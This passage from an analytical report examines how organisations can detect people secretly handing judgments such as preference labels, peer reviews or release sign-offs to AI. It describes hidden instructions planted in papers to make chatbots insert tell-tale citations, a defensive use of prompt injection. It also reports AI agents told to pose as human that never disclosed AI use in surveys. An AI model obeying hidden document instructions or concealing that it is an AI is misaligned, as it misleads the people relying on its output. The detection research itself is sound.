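Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of mixing complicated and unrealistic for someone trying to save effort. That may be true of deliberate cheating, but people also mix their views with a chatbot's without intending to cheat, as workers did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Undisclosed AI assistance may therefore be harder to detect than outright copying. Zhang and colleagues leave separating harmful cheating from useful collaboration to future work.

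Conditioning on Z also becomes risky if models are much better than people at the task. Suppose most people miss the same subtle bug in a piece of code and the model catches it. Z doesn't explain why those people agree, so the method rewards them for sharing a mistake.

### A dataset, a worker and a single label

These methods are most informative about a whole dataset. Suppose a vendor pays some workers to label under supervision and finds that they score 0.22 on average, as in the earlier example. If a fifth of the workers on the main project copy the model, both members of a random pair will be honest 0.8² = 64% of the time, and all other pairs score zero. The average should then be 0.64 × 0.22, or about 0.14. A vendor that measured 0.14 could estimate that a fifth of its workers were copying, if both groups had the same questions and instructions.

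A worker's score is stronger evidence when they have answered more questions. By a rough calculation for the same example, chance would typically move a worker's score by about 0.05 over 180 questions and by 0.14 over 20. After 180 questions, someone who copied every answer would usually stand out from honest colleagues. Someone who copied half would score about 0.11 on average and be harder to identify. Twenty questions would not be enough to identify either reliably. If few workers copy, many of those with suspicious scores will be honest.

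An honest person with unusual tastes can also score low. Someone whose preferences were unrelated to everyone else's would score zero, just as a copier would. A developer that removed its lowest scorers might lose some of the variety it was paying for, and could disproportionately remove people from groups with few members in the workforce.

Neither method would reliably detect a contractor who had lent an account to another person. That person's judgments are human, so they lack the AI bias that J-Detector detects. Peer prediction could even reward someone who answers through several accounts. In the earlier example, if that person gave identical answers from every account, any two of the accounts would agree on 100% of the same questions and 58% of mismatched ones. Their score would be 0.42, almost twice that of two honest people.

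A single label reveals little about whether an AI made the judgment. Conditioned peer prediction scores a worker 1, 0 or −1 on each question. In the example, an honest worker gets −1 about 10% of the time and a copier 21% of the time, so a −1 only about doubles the odds that the worker copied. J-Detector does not do much better with a single HelpSteer3 preference, where its F1 is 63.9.

These methods are therefore a poor fit for most sign-offs. An executive who approves four models a year produces only four answers to analyze, and no colleagues independently answer the same questions. Severity ratings in red teaming are more promising, because testers may produce hundreds of them on a fixed scale, and a company could ask two testers to rate the same outputs.

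The method might also work on written findings if several people examined the same material. Zhang and colleagues tried an informal version of it on reviews of 500 conference papers. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores for its attitude to things like novelty and writing quality, removed what the scores shared with an AI review of the same paper, and compared what was left. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. Because the method compares opinions instead of wording, it could in principle clear a reviewer who used a chatbot only to polish the prose. But a company would need several auditors to assess the same evidence separately, and recording how one auditor worked would usually be cheaper.

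## Detecting substitution from the record of the work

A company that records how people work can sometimes check a single judgment, which is rarely possible from the answers alone. A rater who took four seconds to choose between two long essays can't have read both. Such records are better for showing that someone skipped the work than that they did it, since a rater can leave two essays on the screen for ten minutes without reading either.

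### What a labelling platform can record

Pasted text is a useful sign of substitution when raters have to write a critique or an explanation. A single paste is weak evidence, because about 31% of the participants in Xu and Malkin's drone survey copied or pasted at least once, so the researchers looked for repeated pasting. Pasted text can also show where it came from. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a message that pops up when a user selects part of ChatGPT's reply, and deleted those words before submitting.

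A log of pasting misses answers that were retyped from another source, and it flags honest people who draft their answers elsewhere. A platform can block pasting, but Veselovsky and colleagues warn that this also removes pasting as evidence. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, 13.7% of the responses had no record of typing, possibly because those participants had altered the survey page.

A rater who only marks answer A as better has nothing to paste. The platform can still record how often they leave the page, but this is weak evidence of substitution. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched away at least as many times as there were open questions. These flags matched their main method for 79.9% of participants, but treating everyone as honest would have matched it for about 77%. A careful rater may leave the page to look up a fact, and the log would not show a chatbot used on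 another device.

Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors look for very fast work as one sign of AI use, according to Cox. Slow work is much weaker evidence that a human did it. The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged for AI use were, if anything, slower than the others, and AI agents can be slow too. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. People were paid for about five minutes' work on the survey, and the agents' median times ranged from about one minute to more than ten.

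Screenshots can show a chatbot open beside the task. If a chatbot is on the screen for 5% of a contractor's working time, a single random screenshot has a 5% chance of showing it, but 60 random screenshots have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. They may not show what the contractor was using it for. Checking the name of a chemical could look the same as asking which answer to choose.

Vendors can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. These catch people who answer at random, but a chatbot will usually get them right. Questions that people and chatbots answer differently are more informative. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people flagged for AI use, 16 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. Such questions can stop working when models change, and they would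 cast suspicion on a person who sincerely chose Turing.

Identity checks show that an account belongs to a real person. AlgorithmWatch reports that workers on AI training platforms submit their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. These checks can't establish who does the work a month later, as the trade in rented accounts shows. Photographing the worker at random moments would be a better test, but the account's owner could still sit next to the person making the choices. Location checks can catch some rented accounts, but they may also flag an honest contractor who is travelling.

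None of the checks that Rilla and colleagues tried caught every agent. Logging pastes caught two of the nine on every run and never caught the other seven. Google's reCAPTCHA, a test for automated visitors, always caught two others. The agents differed from people most in their written answers, which is a good reason to ask raters for a short explanation as well as a choice.

### Detectors of AI-written text

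The best detectors now rarely mistake long human texts for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them on AI-written passages and on 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms and Originality.ai raised 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. All three missed at most 0.7% of the passages a model wrote from a simple prompt, but they did worse when the model imitated a particular author. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. It caught about 71% of the AI-written texts in languages other than English.

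These results may not carry over to a rater's one-sentence explanation. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that detectors are meant for long text. A vendor could, however, examine all of a person's short answers together. Error rates also depend on the settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-alarm rate on old essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use. Two good detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated.

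Detectors may repeatedly flag the same people by mistake. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing carefully in a second language often use a narrower range of words, according to HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers. It also notes that a plagiarism checker can show the copied text, but a detector can't produce evidence for anyone to check. A contractor whose work is wrongly flagged therefore has very little evidence to dispute.

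Detectors may deter people from using AI even if they can't prove much about an individual. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle, a teacher, describes running the AI detector Pangram on samples of 50 student responses a term. The share flagged as AI or mixed fell from 42% to 6% in the term when Reagle told students about the detector and gave zeros for AI-written work. Some students presumably stopped using AI, while others may have learned to hide it.

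### Hidden instructions

A document can carry an instruction that people don't see but a language model reads, such as white text on a white page. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used such instructions to catch peer reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes. In their most reliable version, the hidden instruction was to begin the review with an invented citation with a random surname and year. The models did so in 98.6% of reviews when the instruction was in white text. At least 94% of the citations remained after another model paraphrased the review.

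The random choice limits false accusations. The researchers drew each citation from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. A human reviewer might happen to cite one of these, but this would lead to a false accusation only if the organisers had hidden that same citation in that paper. The chance of falsely accusing anyone at all is therefore no more than:

coincidental matches in all the reviews / possible citations

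The 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT, contained about 320 coincidental matches. Dividing 320 by 109,989 gives a risk of about 0.3% of making at least one false accusation in the batch. If a batch has more matches than the organisers' chosen limit allows, the method sets aside some reviews or citations before anyone checks which citation belonged to which paper.

Rao and colleagues added 100 AI-written reviews to the real ones. With the risk of any false accusation capped at 1%, the method caught all 100 and falsely flagged no one. With a 0.1% cap, it caught 92. It did equally well on 28,028 reviews from 2024. Hidden technical terms worked much worse under the same kind of cap, because there were only 1,000 of them and real reviews contained four or five on average.

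This guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone writes, so it protects second-language writers as well as everyone else. But it covers only chance matches. A reviewer who notices the hidden text and quotes it in a complaint could also trigger the test, so someone has to read each flagged review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a test of this kind in 2026. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers said whether they wanted to work under a ban on language models or a policy that allowed some help. The organisers describe the test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). In each paper they hid an instruction telling a model to include two phrases, drawn from a list of 170,000, in its review. Most models they tried followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

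The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban had used a language model, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of the total. Many of them were reviewing on behalf of a paper they had submitted, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. The organisers checked every flagged review by hand, then calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one.

The true number was probably higher, since the method was public for most of the review period and mainly catches careless copying. The hidden phrases also don't show who formed the judgment. Agarwal and colleagues say only that each reviewer used a language model at some point. The evidence is more suggestive for the 51 people with violations in more than half of their reviews, and *AI's latest casualty* argues that it is reasonable to suspect them of having a chatbot do their thinking.

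Some researchers dislike being tested this way. When the NeurIPS conference also hid instructions in papers, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on. Auer told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he found the hidden text while converting a paper to another format. He thought the paper's authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's test, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. Auer's mistake is a stronger objection than the damage to trust, because a test of reviewers nearly harmed authors who had done nothing wrong.

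A vendor could adapt the method to preference labels by hiding an instruction in each comparison that tells a language model to prefer an answer the vendor picked at random. An honest rater would match the hidden choice about half the time, and would match it in 18 or more of 20 comparisons only about once in 5,000 attempts. Someone who copied from a chatbot that obeyed 80% of the time would reach 18 or more about two times in three.

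Chatbots may stop obeying hidden instructions. In the tests by Rilla and colleagues, one hidden instruction caught five of the nine agents on every run but never caught the other four. The same kind of instruction hidden in two other ways caught almost none. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* also advises researchers to keep such text invisible to participants, since reading it could change how they behave.

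### What a flag proves about one worker

Retraction Watch reported a test in which Prolific's checker flagged none of 124 surveys completed by humans. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. The table applies this upper limit to a vendor with 10,000 contractors and assumes that the checker catches everyone who cheats.

| Share of contractors who cheat | Cheaters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who cheated |
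|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 238 | 30% |
| 9% | 900 | 218 | 80% |
| 33% | 3,300 | 161 | 95% |

Most of the people flagged are innocent when few people cheat. If a third cheat, 95% of those flagged are guilty, but a vendor that dismissed everyone flagged would still dismiss 161 honest people, so the 95% is less reassuring for the contractors than for the vendor. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of flagged people who are guilty in the first row would be 91% instead of 30%, so it is worth testing a checker on many more than 124 people before relying on it.

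False alarms also accumulate when a vendor checks every task. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors are unrelated, the vendor will flag 18% of honest contractors at least once over 200 tasks. Rao and colleagues avoid this by setting their false-alarm limit for the whole batch of reviews.

How certain a vendor needs to be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, gives a rule for deciding whether to reject a conference paper, which applies equally well to dismissing a contractor. Act on a flag only if the probability of guilt is greater than:

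cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case)

If dismissing an honest contractor is nine times as bad as keeping a dishonest one, the vendor should be more than 90% sure.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag some people who did their own thinking. In Jessica's example, 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do much of the thinking and writing, and 20% do their own thinking but have AI write it up. The detector would flag everyone in the last two groups, so a third of the people it flagged would have done their own thinking. It would also flag a contractor who chooses between two answers unaided and asks a chatbot to write the critique. The contractor may have broken the rules, but the preference label is still a human judgment.

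A single flag is therefore usually a reason to look further, not to dismiss someone. A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest people, it would flag about 80 cheaters and 12 honest people among the 338 flagged in the first row of the table, so 87% of those who failed both checks would be guilty. Heavy pasting and a lack of typing don't count as separate checks, since an honest person who drafts in a word processor will fail both.

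The vendor could also pay a suspected contractor to do similar tasks under supervision, then compare the results. Removing doubtful labels from a dataset requires less evidence than dismissing the person who made them.

The instructions that Cox obtained require the grounds for suspicion to be kept secret, so an honest contractor can't explain a habit that counted against them. Someone at the vendor who wasn't involved in the original decision could at least examine the evidence and hear the contractor's account before a dismissal.

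Monitoring also intrudes on workers' privacy. Screenshots can capture private messages or a bank balance, and a record of typing may preserve sentences the worker deleted. On a project like OpenAI's Project Lily, the contractor's screen also shows a real ChatGPT user's conversation, so every recording creates another copy of it. Xu and Malkin told participants what they would record, and recommend screen recording only as a last resort. Recording only a random sample of work and deleting the recordings after checking them would limit the intrusion.

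### Testing a sign-off

An executive who approves a model's release may leave only a signature and no text to test, but the company can still compare the time they took with the length of the material. At 250 words a minute, a 60,000-word safety case takes four hours to read, so an executive who approved it 20 minutes after receiving it can't have read it all. That may be acceptable if a deputy had read it and the executive claimed only to have read the summary. It would be a serious problem if the executive was recorded as having reviewed the full document.

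A log of which files someone opened has similar limits. If an auditor reports manually reviewing 500 transcripts but the log shows they opened only 12, the report is false unless they read copies elsewhere. If the log shows they opened all 500, they may have read them closely, skimmed them or asked a model to summarise them.

Planted errors can test whether anyone is checking. Airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Screeners then see weapons more often, which may also help, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. A company could plant a false result in a safety case and see whether the reviewer questions it.

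The choice of error matters because someone can check the work and still miss a subtle error. Experienced contractors missed many planted bugs in the CriticGPT study. Participants in the emissions study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. If the misses are independent, someone who checked as well as they did would miss three wrong digits in a row only 0.6% of the time, but three of the harder errors 33% of the time. Of the two, only missing the three wrong digits would be good evidence that no one had checked.

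A reviewer with an AI assistant might also pass a planted-error test because the assistant found the error. To test the person, the company could plant the error in the assistant's summary. If the summary gives a refusal rate of 98% and the original table gives 89%, the reviewer will notice the difference only by opening the table. The company would have to keep a list of its planted errors and correct them before anyone made the final decision, since a forgotten one could lead to a bad release.

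A second reviewer can examine a sample of the same evidence, such as 50 transcripts, without AI help and without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. This takes much less work than repeating the whole audit. If the first reviewer agreed with an AI grader on 98% of the sample and the second on 85%, the first may have deferred to the grader or may have known the subject better, so a third person should look at the cases where the two reviewers disagreed.

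Someone could also ask the signer to defend the decision, much as universities question doctoral candidates about their theses. Useful questions include which result worried them most and what would have made them refuse. A signer who can't name evidence against the release probably didn't weigh it. Good answers prove less, because a person can memorise reasons from an AI summary, so it would help to include questions about evidence the summary left out. An honest signer may forget details after a few months, so it would also help to ask within a day or two.

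### What a provenance record would contain

One conference has already required some authors to show how they used AI. The position-paper track of NeurIPS, for papers that argue for a view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. After running Pangram on the submissions, NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of 969 papers and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. Their authors had to provide a version history showing the paper before AI use, immediately after the largest AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

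The organisers had used passages from only ten papers to test how Pangram handled different kinds of AI use, so it was sensible to let authors respond when the evidence was less clear. The same three stages would also suit a provenance record for a judgment, which could show what a person thought before seeing any AI output, what the AI provided, and what the person finally decided.

| | Preference label | Release approval |
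|---|---|---|
| Who judged | An account linked to a verified person, with the identity stored separately | The signer, and whoever formed each judgment the signer relied on |
| Evidence | The prompt and both answers | The version of the safety case, the files opened and the time spent |
| First verdict | The rater's choice before any AI help | The signer's provisional view and main doubts before reading an AI summary |
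| AI help | The model, its version and what it showed the rater | The same for each AI grader and summary, with its known error rates |
| Final verdict | The final choice and whether it changed | The decision, the reasons for it and any recorded disagreement |
| Checks | Results on questions with known answers | Results of planted errors and second reviews |

A labelling platform could collect nearly everything in the middle column automatically, and it would have to, because no one will pay a rater to spend two minutes documenting a thirty-second choice. But a release approval justifies hours of record-keeping, and financial auditors already document who performed and reviewed each part of their work.

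An automatic record is also harder to falsify than a form that people fill in themselves. But it won't show that someone used a private chatbot unless they report it, so even a good provenance record depends partly on honesty.

### Whether people admit to using AI

Many people don't admit to using AI. Xu and Malkin asked their participants whether they had used it and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 people on Prolific said yes, although the researchers had flagged five of them for AI use. On Mechanical Turk, with pasting allowed, 19 of 49 people said yes, while the researchers flagged 41. Some of those 19 may have been clicking at random.

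Asking workers whether they used a language model can still reveal use that other methods miss. In the 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers admitted using one even though neither the classifier nor the researchers' strictest criteria had flagged them.

Professional reputation doesn't guarantee honesty either. NeurIPS required authors to state how they had used AI. The papers it rejected included 22 in which Pangram had flagged at least half the text and the authors had declared no AI use or omitted the declaration. The ICML reviewers had explicitly promised not to use language models.

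A denial may also be true. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes a journalist who contacted three writers accused of using AI. One denied using it, one used ChatGPT only to check grammar, and one had sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited. A detector classed one of the articles as entirely AI-generated, while a research database classed it as "mixed". The lead researcher replied that her team reports overall trends and does not accuse individuals.

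Whether AI agents disclose AI use seems to depend on their instructions. In Xu and Malkin's tests, Claude's browser agent reported AI use in 34 of the 35 surveys it completed, and Perplexity's did so in 27 of 28. Rilla and colleagues told their nine agents to identify as human, and six of them did not disclose AI use in any of their 40 runs.

Companies would probably get more honest answers if people lost nothing by admitting to permitted help. A contractor who could lose their job for using a grammar checker has a strong reason to hide it. If the vendor allowed grammar checkers but required contractors to declare them, honest contractors would have less to hide, and the vendor could compare a sample of the declarations with recorded work.
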